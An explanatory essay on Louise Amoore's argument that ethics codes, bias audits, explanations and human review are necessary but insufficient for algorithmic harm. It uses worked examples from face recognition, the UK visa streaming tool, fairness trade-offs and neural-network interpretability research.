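# Louise Amoore's critique of AI ethics principles and technical fixes for algorithmic harm

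## Louise Amoore and her claim that algorithms are political

Louise Amoore (born 1972) is a British political geographer at Durham University. She studies how states use data, biometrics and machine learning to decide whom to admit, search, detain or watch. Her best-known book, *Cloud Ethics* (2020), is about machine learning algorithms, programs that derive rules from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Governments and companies have responded to worries about such programs with a fairly standard set of remedies: codes of ethical principles, audits for bias, explanations of outputs, and a human who makes the final decision. Amoore argues that these remedies cannot settle the political questions the programs raise, but she does not argue that they are useless. Much of the disagreement about her work concerns the difference between those two claims.

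Amoore trained in politics, international studies and modern languages, and wrote first about globalisation and work. *The Politics of Possibility* (2013) made her name in the study of security. The biography on the Leverhulme Centre for Algorithmic Life's *Louise Amoore* page describes it as an account of how border and security agencies moved from calculating statistical probabilities to acting on mere possibilities. After 2001, security agencies took methods that retailers had developed to find people they had never met who might buy, and used them to look for attackers they had no record of. For *Cloud Ethics* she sat with computer scientists who were building models for a border and immigration team, and interviewed surgeons who operate with robots.

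She also helped to write ethics guidance for the British state. She joined the Biometrics and Forensics Ethics Group, an unpaid committee that advises Home Office ministers, in December 2017 according to Durham University's case study *Biometric data in the age of algorithms*, or in March 2018 according to the Home Office's *Biometrics and Forensic Ethics Group Members* (2018). With three colleagues she wrote the group's *Facial Recognition Briefing* (2019), which set out nine principles for police use of live face recognition, including necessity, proportionality and the avoidance of bias. Durham credits the briefing with a call for police trials to cease until a legal framework existed, but its recommendation was only that trials should meet the usual standards of scientific experiments in the meantime. Durham also credits her advice with improvements to the Home Office's data protection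 impact assessments, the forms on which officials set out a project's risks. These now cover the trialling and recalibration of a system. Universities write such case studies to demonstrate their influence, so the size of her effect is uncertain, but she plainly has first-hand experience of ethics procedures. The group's chair announced Amoore's "unexpected" resignation at the June 2023 meeting, and the group's *BFEG meeting minutes* give no reason.

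Since 2020 she has led Algorithmic Societies, a project funded by the European Research Council. She also directs the Leverhulme Centre for Algorithmic Life, which opened in October 2025 with £10 million for ten years, according to Durham University's *International research centre launches to explore impact of AI and algorithms* (2025). Its partner universities are York, Edinburgh, Amsterdam and Duke.

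Outside the book, Amoore has made her case mostly in interviews and short pieces:

- Woznicki, in *The politics of artificial intelligence*, interviewed her for the magazine Eurozine in October 2018.
- Her Guardian essay on the British exam-grading protests, *Why "Ditch the algorithm" is the future of political protest* (2020), appeared that August.
- Dwyer and O'Grady, in *AAG Book Review*, collected commentaries on *Cloud Ethics* by fellow geographers, to which she replied in 2021.
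- The UNSW Centre for Ideas' *Cloud Ethics* is an online conversation with the law professor Fleur Johns. Amoore places it a year and a half after the book, so around the end of 2021.
- The Good Robot's *Why Machine Learning is Political with Louise Amoore* is a podcast from the period when the pandemic was holding up her fieldwork.
- Amoore, Campolo and Jacobsen (2024), in *A world model*, written with a fourth colleague, took the argument to generative AI.
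- Amoore (2025) turned, again with colleagues, to the instructions that people type into such systems, in *Politics of the prompt*. In a post about that work Amoore mentioned plans for an event on the subject in 2026.

### How a score becomes a stop

Amoore's argument depends on how a neural network works, which even a very small network can show. She gave Johns the example of police using face recognition to monitor a protest crowd. The system produces a number for each face, such as 0.67, and somebody becomes a person of interest because of that number.

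Suppose, to keep the arithmetic short, that the number depends on two inputs. One is how closely the face resembles a picture on a police watchlist, say 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. The other is how much the person has posted about the protest, say 0.5. The network multiplies each input by a weight, a number that fixes how much that input counts. With weights of 2 and 1.2, and a constant of −1.5, the sum is

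2 × 0.8 + 1.2 × 0.5 − 1.5 = 0.7

Another function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), converts any sum z to a number between 0 and 1. For z = 0.7 it gives 0.67. Larger networks repeat this step many times in layers, and the results of one layer become the inputs to the next. An image-recognition network can have millions of weights.

Engineers set the weights by training the network on examples for which they know the right answer. They measure the gap between the answer and the output, then pass that error backwards through the layers, shifting each weight a little in the direction that would have narrowed the gap. If officers stop the person who scored 0.67 and find that they have the wrong man, the right answer was 0. One corrective step of moderate size (a learning rate of 0.5, with the usual error measure) lowers the weights to about 1.73 and 1.03 and the constant to about −1.83. Another person with exactly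 the same two inputs would then score 0.52.

Each score triggers an alert only if it is above a threshold that somebody has chosen. With a threshold of 0.6, the first person triggers an alert and the second does not. At 0.5 both do, and at 0.7 neither does, though the weights have not changed. People move thresholds in practice. Amoore and her co-authors on the Biometrics and Forensics Ethics Group warned that operators who get too few matches may adjust the threshold to get more, some of them false. She told Woznicki that she had very often heard analysts and police operators say they could just move the threshold if the output was not useful.

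### Propositions, attributes and foreclosure

Amoore thinks it is misleading to describe an algorithm as a recipe, a series of steps that leads to a result, as people often do. In a 1952 BBC radio debate that she discusses in the book, Alan Turing agreed with a philosopher and a neurosurgeon that a machine could count as learning only if it learned something beyond what people had taught it, and a recipe does not allow for that. Her own definition, "an arrangement of propositions", draws on the mathematician Keith Devlin, who stresses the many ways elements can combine. In the crowd example, the propositions implicit in the arithmetic are that this face is like that one, that posting about a protest bears on whether the police should take an interest, and that 0.67 is close enough. Someone who thinks of an algorithm as a recipe will check whether the machine carried out the steps correctly.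 Amoore wants people to ask how else the parts could have been combined, and to treat the choice of data, the weights, the threshold and each later adjustment as points where they might object.

Amoore calls algorithms political in this sense. She said on The Good Robot that "the adjustment of weights always implies there were alternatives". That is true of every model, including one that sorts parcels, but a choice among alternatives becomes political when it distributes burdens among people who could reasonably disagree about it. The choice of threshold for a protest crowd clearly does this. A lower threshold finds more wanted people but also stops more strangers, and arithmetic can't settle how many strangers it is acceptable to stop to find one wanted person.

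The claim is harder to defend for individual weights, because no person chose them and nobody can say what most of them represent. Jeffery (2021), in *Louise Amoore, Cloud Ethics*, calls the politicising of weights perhaps the book's most ambitious and controversial point. She reports that scientists had cautioned against it, since even a model's creators do not know exactly how its weights work. Amoore answers that this ignorance is the reason to treat weights as political, because a society that acts on numbers it does not understand is already making decisions without knowing their basis. This describes the problem fairly but does not show how a citizen could contest one weight among several million, whereas a council or a court could debate a threshold.

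The subtitle of *Cloud Ethics* is *Algorithms and the Attributes of Ourselves and Others*. An attribute here is a fragment of data about a person or thing, which a model compares with fragments from many others. Amoore's example is a young man whom police keep in custody because a model gives him a high score for likelihood to abscond. His data lie close to patterns that the model drew from many people he has never met. He need not fit a fixed profile of an absconder, of the sort that nineteenth-century statisticians built around the average man. A person's score in the toy network also depends on data about other people. The second person's score fell from 0.67 to 0.52 because of what officers learned about the first.

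Amoore concludes that control over one's own data does little to protect other people. She told Johns that she had protested to a supermarket manager about face recognition at the till. The shop deleted the images, but she was not satisfied, because she expected her face would still help adjust the match scores that the system later applied to someone else.

That expectation holds only if the supplier feeds such scans back into the system. Many models keep fixed weights between updates, so the relevant "others" are the people in the original training data rather than yesterday's shoppers. The protest example also combines two kinds of system. The live face recognition that the Biometrics and Forensics Ethics Group described matches faces against a watchlist, while the social media feeds that Amoore adds fit better with a model that scores risk. Her point about attributes is strongest for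 the risk model, where other people's histories largely determine the score.

Amoore uses the word "foreclosure" for what happens when a system reduces many possible futures to one output and somebody acts on it in advance. For example, when officials refuse a visa because of a score, the applicant never lives the life that would have shown whether the score was right, and the officials never find out either. As Amoore understands the harm, greater accuracy would not remove it, because acting on even a good prediction takes away the person's chance to turn out otherwise.

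Her main illustration is Baltimore in 2015, where protests followed the death of Freddie Gray, a young Black man, from injuries he suffered in police custody. *Cloud Ethics review by Erin McElroy* notes that Baltimore County Police used Geofeedia, a mapping platform, to target protesters. Amoore told Woznicki that algorithms "detected hints of unrest" among the city's Black population. The authorities then acted pre-emptively, she said, keeping high school students off the buses that would have taken them to the protest, arresting people over what they had posted, and picking out groups by image recognition. A passage of the book that Pip Thornton quotes in Dwyer and O'Grady's forum describes a neural network extracting the words "police terror" from placards in Instagram photographs and using them as inputs. Amoore says the protesters could not gather in the street because "their attributes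 had already gathered in a risk model".

Baltimore is good evidence for one half of the definition, because on Amoore's account the authorities acted against students who had not yet joined any protest. It is weaker evidence for the other half, the reduction of many futures to one output. Amoore gives no score, threshold or model for any of these decisions, and police forces broke up gatherings because of rumours long before they had neural networks. Most plausibly, the software let the authorities check more posts and pictures than any team of officers could have read in time.

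### Necessary but insufficient

Amoore thinks the usual remedies are needed but not enough, a more measured verdict than the tone of her work sometimes suggests. In her reply to the reviewers, she called the public registers in which Helsinki and Amsterdam list the algorithms they use "important" but also "insufficient". She called the protest by Google employees against Project Maven, a US military programme that applied the company's image recognition to drone footage, necessary and "far from sufficient". The employees' objection separated war from commerce, so it did not address other research on object recognition that Google and the US Department of Defense were both funding. She told Johns that the work of Foxglove, a legal group that had challenged a Home Office visa algorithm, was "necessary, but it's insufficient". Her position is modelled on the philosopher Jacques Derrida's remark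 that we need human rights but they always fall short, so we should never stop questioning them.

Amoore's thesis is that codes, audits, explanations and human review are often worth having, but that even when they work as intended, they leave open what a system weighs, whose data it learns from and which futures it closes off. She has also made stronger claims. She told Woznicki in 2018 that there is "no transparency or accountability" in the space where designers tune a model towards its target, and she wrote in 2021 that algorithms cannot be accountable in the sense of giving a clear-sighted account, though they can give partial ones. These are claims of impossibility, so they need a separate argument. That argument would have to show that no remedy of this kind could ever work, not just that nobody has yet carried one out properly.

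It is also easy to call a remedy insufficient, since almost any safeguard is insufficient for something. Amoore told Johns that she deliberately did not map out a political project in the book, and Jeffery counts the absence of policy recommendations among its greatest merits. Without such recommendations, the case against each remedy has to be made separately, by naming a harm that would remain even if the remedy worked perfectly.

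## Bias audits and fairness corrections

A bias audit compares how a system treats different groups of people, such as men and women or holders of different passports. An auditor can compare outcomes, such as the share of each group that the system flags for extra checks. If there are records of how the cases turned out, the auditor can also compare errors, such as the share of harmless people in each group whom the system flagged. Engineers can correct a gap in three places. They can change the data, by dropping an input or giving some training examples more weight. They can change the model, such as by adding a training penalty that grows with the difference between the groups' scores. Or they can leave the model unchanged and move the score threshold for flagging someone.

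Amoore doubts that bias audits and fairness corrections can deliver what people hope for. She told Woznicki that adjusting the training data or the source code cannot simply remove discrimination, since machine learning algorithms "need assumptions and bias in order to function". In the UNSW Centre for Ideas conversation, she told Fleur Johns that the question of bias had haunted her longest, because it is difficult to say that she is not looking for an unbiased algorithm.

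### What the computer scientists meant by bias

Amoore traces this view to her fieldwork with the in-house computer scientists on the border and immigration team. As they looked over their data and played with the model, she noticed that they used "bias" to mean the weights and talked about it as something productive, which she did not expect. She then found the same usage in computer science textbooks and journals. By her own account, she was already uncomfortable, as a political scientist, with the idea that anything could be neutral or stand outside relations of power. So the fieldwork probably gave her a technical vocabulary for a view she already leaned towards.

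Amoore argues that a network has to weight some signals above others, or it would have nothing definite to pass to the next layer. Weighting is therefore part of what a model is, and nobody can remove it. The weights also keep changing after deployment, as the system processes new crowds and new applicants, so she asks where a correction would begin. She concludes that nobody will ever be able to say that an algorithm is completely fair or non-discriminatory.

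Amoore's point about continual change supports her critique less than she needs it to. An auditor can test a model while its weights are fixed. If the weights change, or different people start to apply, the audit is out of date and the model needs a new one.

### Two senses of one word

The bigger problem with the part about weighting is that "bias" changes meaning between the premise and the conclusion. The border scientists were talking about statistical bias, which is any built-in preference or assumption that lets a model favour some signals or answers over others. (Engineers also call the constant in a network its "bias", such as the −1.5 in the face recognition example.) People who ask for a bias audit are worried about discriminatory bias, which is unjust disadvantage to a social group in a model's outputs or errors. Every model needs statistical bias, but it doesn't follow that every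 model must discriminate unjustly between people. A machine that separates ripe tomatoes from green ones has to weight colour above shape, and doing so wrongs no social group.

The two are linked in some systems, and the philosopher Catherine Stinson describes one such link in *Algorithms Are Not Neutral* (2022). Her example is collaborative filtering, which recommends things that people with similar tastes have liked. It favours popular items and works worse for people with unusual tastes. Users can only respond to what the system recommended, so training on their responses reinforces the bias towards popular items. Stinson argues that people at the margins of the data are often people whom society already marginalises, so a statistical bias leads to discriminatory outcomes even when the data are clean and the programmers mean well. This supports Amoore's suspicion that cleaning the data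 is not enough. But Stinson identifies a particular mechanism, and an auditor could check whether a given system has it and how much harm it does.

Amoore knows that she uses "bias" in more than one sense. Till Straube, one of the geographers in Dwyer and O'Grady's forum, remarked that *Cloud Ethics* often works through double meanings and gave "bias" as one example. He admired the effect and asked how much of it was writing style and how much was deliberate method. Amoore replied that it was risky, but that she seeks out such unsettling moments. The scientists' use of "bias" had surprised her and led her to ask what work goes into making the word mean "not neutral", and what dangers lie in assuming that an algorithm could be unbiased.

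Those are good questions, but a pun can't settle them, and it can mislead readers who agree with her. Emily Gilbert, another contributor to the forum, summarised the argument by writing that all algorithms sort and "thus inherently inscribe and reinscribe prejudice in some way", but prejudice does not follow from sorting. Andrew Dwyer's reading is easier to defend. He distinguished the bias a model needs in its architecture from the bias in the data it learns from, and took Amoore to mean that adjusting the data will never *wholly* resolve the problem. An engineer who works on fairness could accept that and still have reason to continue the work.

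Gilbert also raised an objection. She thought the book gave a more nuanced account of how people and machines are entangled, but left it "less clear" how "racial and other biases can be addressed". Amoore replied that she was concerned with racialised violence that goes far beyond what people call algorithmic bias, and admitted that she had only begun the work. Her reply is candid but doesn't meet the objection. If every model is biased in the sense that matters, people lose a way of saying that one visa system treats Nigerians worse than another does, and applicants need to be able to say that.

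### The visa streaming tool

In 2015, the Home Office introduced a "streaming tool" that rated each visa application red, amber or green according to how much scrutiny officials should give it. UK Human Rights Blog's *Government Scraps Immigration “Streaming Tool” before Judicial Review* (2020) explains that an official who wanted to approve a red application had to justify the decision to a more senior officer. About 99.5% of green applications succeeded, compared with 48.59% of red ones.

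Nationality counted towards the rating. According to Foxglove's *Home Office says it will abandon its racist visa algorithm*, people from a secret list of suspect nationalities automatically got a red score. But in the Home Office's *Network consolidation ICIBI formal response*, officials described the list as one of several criteria that the tool applied together. The Home Office never disclosed the exact weighting, so outsiders could not check which account was right.

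A nationality could get onto the list through a high number of "adverse events", which included refused visas as well as overstaying. A red rating made refusal more likely, and each refusal counted against the nationality, which kept it on the list. The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants, a charity that Foxglove represented, argued in its legal challenge that this loop made the tool's results irrational as well as discriminatory.

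The Home Office withdrew the whole tool in August 2020, before any hearing. It denied that the tool was discriminatory, and no court ruled on the question. Amoore had told Johns that the lawyers found a breach of the Equality Act and got some of the input data removed. She also simplified the law, because the Act lets officials examine some nationalities more rigorously if a minister has authorised it. Much of the dispute was about whether the ratings had gone beyond setting the level of scrutiny and started to influence decisions.

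The gap in success rates doesn't settle this, since red applications may have been weaker. Foxglove also relied on a 2017 inspection report. According to the UK Human Rights Blog, that report found that the tool had become a "de facto decision-making tool". Neal (2023), then Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration, described the report more cautiously in *An inspection of visit visa operations*, saying it had expressed concern that the tool *might* become one. But a manager told Neal's inspectors that under the old system "red was refuse and green was issue", which is much closer to what the charity had alleged.

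Amoore said that even with nationality removed as an input, the other inputs and weights could still produce racial discrimination in forms that are harder to see. She mentioned governments' interest in using deep learning to judge whether a marriage is genuine.

The Home Office's next step partly supports her argument. Its first replacement was a manual checklist of four "person-centric attributes". Officials asked whether applicants had recently travelled to Britain or Ireland or lived in Europe's Schengen or economic area, whether the trip would cost more than a tenth of their income, whether they or their sponsor had been in work for two years, and whether they would stay less than a month. Anyone who met fewer than three conditions was referred to a more senior decision maker as a "complex" case. The checklist left out nationality, but it asked about past travel to Europe, which is much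 easier for people from some countries than for others.

In October 2021, less than fifteen months after the withdrawal, the Home Office reintroduced a list of nationalities for more rigorous examination, with a minister's authorisation. Refusals on certain grounds still count towards a place on the list, so a narrower version of the old loop is possible. The following month, the Home Office partly automated the routing of applications. By the end of 2022, it had 41 risk profiles, covering 21 nationalities, that sent applications to the complex queue. The profiles combined nationality with other criteria, but some were still broad. One covered all applicants of a certain nationality who asked for a six-month visa at a particular application centre, on the ground that around 6% of people who matched it had gone on to claim asylum.

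The Home Office's *Complexity application routing solution (visits)* (2023) confirms that the routing still differentiates by nationality. From April 2025, the department used the same kind of system for family visas, according to its *Complexity application routing solution (family migration)* (2025).

Removing the data was insufficient, as Amoore had said, but mainly for a reason she did not give. Ministers openly put nationality back, under a power that Parliament had left them, so nobody needed to look inside a model to find it. The case can't test Amoore's claim about learned weights, because neither the streaming tool nor its successor used AI, according to the minister Seema Malhotra's written answer to Parliament (Parallel Parliament, *Visas*, 2024). Amoore's claim would apply more directly to newer tools. *Automated Discrimination* (Chiusi, 2026), written for the campaigners Open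 Rights Group, reports that officials are now trialling or using AI to estimate asylum seekers' ages and summarise their interviews.

### A proxy, with invented numbers

A permitted input can stand in for a forbidden one. As an invented example, suppose engineers have removed nationality from a visa model and retrained it. The new score is 0.7T + 0.3S, where T = 1 if the applicant has never travelled abroad, S = 1 if the applicant has no sponsor, and each is 0 otherwise. The model flags any score above 0.6.

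The model flags everyone who has never travelled (T = 1), because they score at least 0.7, and no one who has travelled (T = 0), because they score at most 0.3. If 80% of nationality group A and 20% of group B have never travelled, the model flags 80% of A and 20% of B, even though it has no information about anyone's nationality. Travel history acts as a proxy for nationality, so the gap between the groups remains, as Amoore warns.

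But an auditor who knows the applicants' nationalities can quickly measure that gap, and engineers can narrow it. Suppose half of each group has no sponsor, whether or not they have travelled.

| Rule | Group A flagged | Group B flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.7T + 0.3S, threshold 0.6 | 80% | 20% |
| 0.7T + 0.3S, threshold 0.8 | 40% | 10% |
| 0.3T + 0.7S, threshold 0.6 | 50% | 50% |

Raising the threshold halves the gap in percentage points, but the model still flags group A four times as often. Swapping the weights closes the gap but moves the burden from first-time travellers to people without sponsors. If travel history was the better predictor of overstaying, officials will also miss more overstayers. Whoever picks a row has to decide how much these effects matter.

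Real audits also find proxies. Neal's inspectors read the Home Office's risk profiles and noticed that many used information about an applicant's location. They warned that this could be indirectly discriminatory because location may correlate with religion or ethnic origin.

### When measures of fairness conflict

A mathematical result supports Amoore's claim that nobody can certify a model as free of bias better than the double meaning of "bias" does. Suppose the invented model keeps its original weights and threshold, each group has 100 applicants, and 25% of first-time travellers and 5% of everyone else would overstay in both groups. Flagged applicants then have the same one in four chance of overstaying in either group. Statisticians call a score with this property calibrated.

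In group A, the model flags 80 people, of whom 20 would overstay and 60 would not. The other 19 harmless applicants are not flagged, so the model wrongly flags 60 out of 79, or 76%. In group B, it flags 20 people, of whom 15 are harmless. That group has 91 harmless applicants, so the model wrongly flags 16% of them. A flag is equally accurate in both groups, since a quarter of the people flagged in each would overstay, but a harmless applicant is far more likely to be flagged in group A.

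The conflict doesn't come from a badly chosen example. Let *p* be the share of a group who would overstay, *v* the share of flagged people who would overstay, and *m* the share of overstayers whom the model misses. Then the share of harmless people whom the model wrongly flags has to be

p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × (1 − m)

If *v* and *m* are the same in both groups, the results can match only if the base rates are equal (the same *p* in each group) or prediction is perfect. Alexandra Chouldechova derived this relation in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017), and Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved a related result for scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). Engineers could equalise the wrongful flags in the example by also flagging 57 of group B's experienced travellers, but flagged travellers would then have a 10% chance of overstaying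 in group B and a 25% chance in group A.

When base rates differ, no imperfect model can pass every reasonable test of fairness at once, so someone has to choose which test to use. Amoore says technical fixes leave this political decision open. An agency can still choose one measure and meet it, so the result doesn't show that corrections are futile. The result also doesn't depend on opaque weights or continual learning, because the same arithmetic would apply to a clerk with a paper checklist.

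The base rates can also be unreliable. The streaming tool's records counted refusals as adverse events, so a nationality's apparent risk partly reflected officials' past suspicion of it. An auditor who accepted those records as a true measure of risk might well have found the tool calibrated.

### What audits achieve in practice

When the Home Secretary withdrew the streaming tool, she undertook to carry out and disclose equality impact assessments for any new system, according to Monckton Chambers' *Nikolaus Grubeck and Ciar McAndrew act for JCWI in successful challenge* (2020). In these assessments, officials estimate how a policy will affect legally protected groups. They are looser than a statistical audit but serve part of the same purpose, and Neal's inspectors checked how well they did so.

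Every risk profile had an equality impact assessment (EIA), and the inspectors thought the quality generally very good. Several used data on the age and sex of past applicants to work out whom a profile would affect. On balance, the inspectors were satisfied that the Home Office was paying due regard to equality. But ten of the 45 assessments were past their review dates, most of them by many months. Five cited Wikipedia for statistics, and one of those referred to an article about the wrong country's population. The Home Office held no data on applicants' religion or sexual orientation, so it could not measure disparities on either ground. At one centre, staff also used a shared digital notebook containing what the inspectors considered de facto risk profiles, which no one had assessed. Some managers seemed to believe that having an assessment was enough to prove compliance, and one told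 the inspectors, "Every question you've asked, is answered in the EIA".

These are failures to do the job properly, so they can't show that audits are limited in principle. A case from Amsterdam comes closer to showing such a limit, because the city made a serious effort. Eileen Guo, Gabriel Geiger and Justin-Casimir Braun's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment to Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes Smart Check, a model the city built to pick out welfare applications for investigation. The city deliberately left out nationality and gender, but in tests the model still wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants more often than Dutch ones. Reweighting the training data narrowed the gap. When the city then tried the model on live applications, the model wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often instead, and the city abandoned the project.

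This is one pilot in one city, but it fits Amoore's expectation that a correction may not hold once a system is used outside the laboratory. City staff found the problem by measuring the gaps again on real applicants.

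## Ethical codes, explanations and human oversight

In Amsterdam, one city government had built and tested the welfare model and could abandon it, but responsibility for a machine's output is often harder to assign. Codes of ethics are meant to place it in rules that developers promise to follow, explanations in a record of how an output arose, and human review in a person who takes the final decision. Amoore thinks none of these can do all that is claimed for it, but her reasons differ and some are stronger than others.

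### Codes of ethics

Amoore objects that a code of ethics stands outside the algorithm. People who write such codes assume that they can already tell good from bad and need only apply that knowledge to the machine, but the machine helps to set what people then treat as normal or suspicious. On The Good Robot, she traced this idea to a computer scientist who worked on both medical diagnosis and gait recognition. To detect anomalies, the scientist told her, "we need to know what good looks like". Once the team had modelled that, it could look for potential threats among whatever didn't fit.

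Suppose a railway company wants to flag people who wait around for an abnormally long time. It sets the limit at three standard deviations above the average wait (the standard deviation measures how widely the waits vary). At a long-distance station, the average is 4 minutes and the standard deviation is 2, so the limit is 10 minutes. At a commuter station, the figures are 2 and 1, so the limit is 5. A woman who waits for 8 minutes would be flagged only at the commuter station. Staff at both stations could obey a code that told them to question only people who behaved abnormally and still treat her differently, because what counts as abnormal has already been calculated from each station's data.

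The example supports Amoore's argument only for rules that take their key terms from the model. It doesn't apply to a rule against using the system on protesters, which would mean the same thing at either station.

Amoore also has a practical reason for her critique. A network that finds breast tumours can have much the same structure as one in an autonomous weapon. Developers often use transfer learning, in which they take a network trained for one task and retrain its last layers for another. People who approve the tumour detector may not know where its earlier layers came from.

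Amoore's main example is the protest against Project Maven. In 2018, thousands of Google employees signed a letter asking the company to stop analysing drone footage for the US military. Google let the contract lapse and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons. To support her complaint that the protest separated war from commerce, Amoore compares Maven with the Dexterity Network (Dex-Net) in Dwyer and O'Grady's forum. In this University of California, Berkeley project, robots learn to grasp household objects from a large database of three-dimensional images. Amoore thinks that such research carries the violence of war into public space because it improves the same ability to pick out bodies and objects, yet an employee who objected to war had no obvious reason to object to a robot that picks up a bottle.

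Amoore told Johns that there are "no low stakes experiments of machine learning", and mentioned a worker who, she said, died in a Volkswagen factory because a robot mistook him for a car door. The death, in Germany in 2015, is poor evidence for her claim, because Volkswagen blamed human error and the machine was a programmed assembly robot. Dex-Net does show that employees can't contain a technique by stopping one contract, but they may still have been right to stop that contract, which was the decision they had some power over.

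A simpler weakness, which can be understood without a theory of algorithms, is that companies can rewrite their own codes of ethics. Google did so in February 2025, when it removed from its principles a commitment not to develop AI for weapons.

Amoore makes moral judgements herself. She said on The Good Robot that many deployments leave her "deeply horrified", especially those designed to rule out any other reading of a person's case. So she can't consistently hold that nobody can tell good uses from bad ones. A more defensible version of her claim is that checking a system once against a fixed list isn't enough, because both the system and people's sense of what is normal change afterwards.

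### Source code and authors

Demands for transparency often start with source code. In a conventional program, the code contains the rules that produce the output. In a neural network, it mostly describes how the layers connect and how training adjusts the weights, so someone could read all of it without learning why one face scored 0.67. In a 2025 interview for the podcast 80,000 Hours, Neel Nanda, who leads a Google DeepMind team that studies the insides of models, described AI models as "grown" rather than designed. Amoore told Woznicki that an image network has parameters "far in excess of what could be meaningfully understood by a human", and that a tiny change inside one layer can shift the output dramatically.

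Amoore doesn't think finding an algorithm's author would help much either. She draws on Michel Foucault and Jacques Derrida, who both questioned whether a writer controls what a text means. In practice, the people who label the training data, the operators who move the threshold and the other models that supply inputs all affect the result.

In the forum, Till Straube suggested the "blame" command in Git, the software that programmers use to track changes, as a useful test case. The command shows who wrote any line of code. An inquiry could use it to find out who wrote the line that set a threshold at 0.6, but not to find the author of a weight, because no one wrote it.

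In August 2017, the New York City council member James Vacca introduced a bill to make city agencies publish the source code of algorithms they used to target services, impose penalties or police people. Agencies would also have had to let the public submit their own data and see what the algorithms produced. The law the council passed that December dropped both requirements and set up a task force to recommend procedures, including one for people who wanted an explanation of a decision. The task force reported in November 2019, after some members had complained that the city wouldn't tell them which systems it used.

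Emily Gilbert, summarising Amoore's view in the forum, wrote that strategies like the 2017 bill "misunderstand the ways algorithms work". This criticism is fair to the part about source code, at least for neural networks, but unfair to the other part. Someone who can submit her own case, change one detail and resubmit it learns how the system treats people like her without reading any code or finding its author.

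The public registers that Helsinki and Amsterdam opened in 2020 require much less than source code. Each entry describes in ordinary language what a system is for, what data it uses and how people oversee it. Amoore seems right that the registers are important but insufficient. Residents can't ask for any account of a system they have never heard of, but an entry describes a system only in general and doesn't explain why a resident got a particular score.

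### Partial accounts and rejected alternatives

Amoore's alternative to full transparency comes from the philosopher Judith Butler, who argues that people can never fully explain themselves, because other people and social norms shaped them before they could tell their own story. We still ask people to account for what they did, and we learn from incomplete answers. Amoore wants to treat algorithms the same way. On The Good Robot, she said the task was "to demand that an account is given even where full accountability falls short".

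Amoore said that deep learning models "are giving accounts of themselves all the time", but a model just leaves evidence of how it works, which somebody has to collect and explain. A person giving an account, by contrast, can answer questions about it and can apologise for what she did or refuse to.

A partial account would include what Amoore calls the "trace of the rejected alternative". The phrase is from the novelist John Fowles, who wrote in his memoirs that he was always aware of the other directions a story could have taken. She finds similar forks in random forests, which combine the results of many branching decision trees, and in government. She told Johns about a whiteboard from the early pandemic that included the note "who do we not save?" An image of it came up when MPs questioned Dominic Cummings, the prime minister's former adviser. Amoore compared the note to a parameter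 in a model, but a committee could ask about it without inspecting a model because someone had kept a picture of the whiteboard.

A partial account of a risk score could start with the small network from the protest example, which gave a person 0.67 against a threshold of 0.6. Investigators could change one thing at a time and record the result.

| Change | Score | Alert? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.67 | Yes |
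| No posts about the protest | 0.52 | No |
| Face match of 0.6 instead of 0.8 | 0.57 | No |
| Weights after one correction from an earlier wrongful stop | 0.52 | No |
| Threshold of 0.7 | 0.67 | No |

The account should also record who set the threshold and when they last changed it, whose data trained the model, and how many people with similar scores turned out to be of no interest to the police. It should list what nobody knows, such as what most of the weights in a larger network represent.

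Engineers already produce some of this, in what they call counterfactual explanations. These usually tell a person what would have had to be different about her, such as a higher income for a loan. Amoore's version also covers what could have been different about the system. The protester could have posted less, but only the police and their supplier could have changed the weights or the threshold. This improves on the usual explanation, and for a model of any size it requires only that somebody can rerun the model with different inputs and settings.

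### How readable neural networks are

Amoore told Woznicki in 2018 that she was sceptical about "opening the black box". Research on interpretability, which studies what happens inside models, has since made her scepticism harder to defend. Nanda told Robert Wiblin in a 2025 interview that networks are "only kind of a black box", because researchers know the mathematics exactly but not what it means. He also doubted how far the work could go, saying that "this idea that we could fully understand the model hasn't really panned out", as quoted in the forum post *Interview: Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*.

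Much of the difficulty was that single neurons, the small units in a network's layers, seemed to respond to several unrelated things. The best-known example is a neuron in an image-recognition model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Many researchers concluded that networks with too few neurons packed unrelated concepts together, which is called superposition. They therefore trained a second model to separate the concepts, and studied its features instead of the original neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that the second model may be unnecessary, because a language model's own neurons gave as sparse a description of its computation as the features of one common kind of second model.

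The dispute became public in October 2026, when Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers, including himself, had misread the early evidence. Cammarata, who works at the AI company Goodfire, had helped find the circuit first used to argue for superposition. In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, he and his colleagues estimated that about 90% of neuron "poles" (a neuron's positive and negative activations, counted separately) had one main job. About 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% were not yet understood. In 2023, an OpenAI project that he started had found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. He calls the essay a working hypothesis and says the exact figures depend on what counts as one job.

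Other researchers were unconvinced. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, Chris Potts of Stanford University said the essay was little more than a hunch and didn't make the underlying problems any easier. Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how a leading model works. Nanda thought Cammarata had used the word "readable" too loosely, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026).

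The figures of 90% and 0.01% could both be roughly right, because a label for each neuron doesn't explain how thousands of neurons produce an answer together. In November, Cammarata and his colleagues published a more technical paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal et al., 2026), which found that neurons are sparse, easy to describe briefly and predictable. In the model they tested for sparsity, predictions became only slightly worse when they kept just the strongest 7.8% of the neurons in the parts of the model chosen for each token (a word or piece of a word).

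*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026, LessWrong) then applied the same test to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons a model needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has so many more neurons that it still needed about twenty times as many for each token. So even if every neuron is readable, a full account of one output gets longer as models grow.

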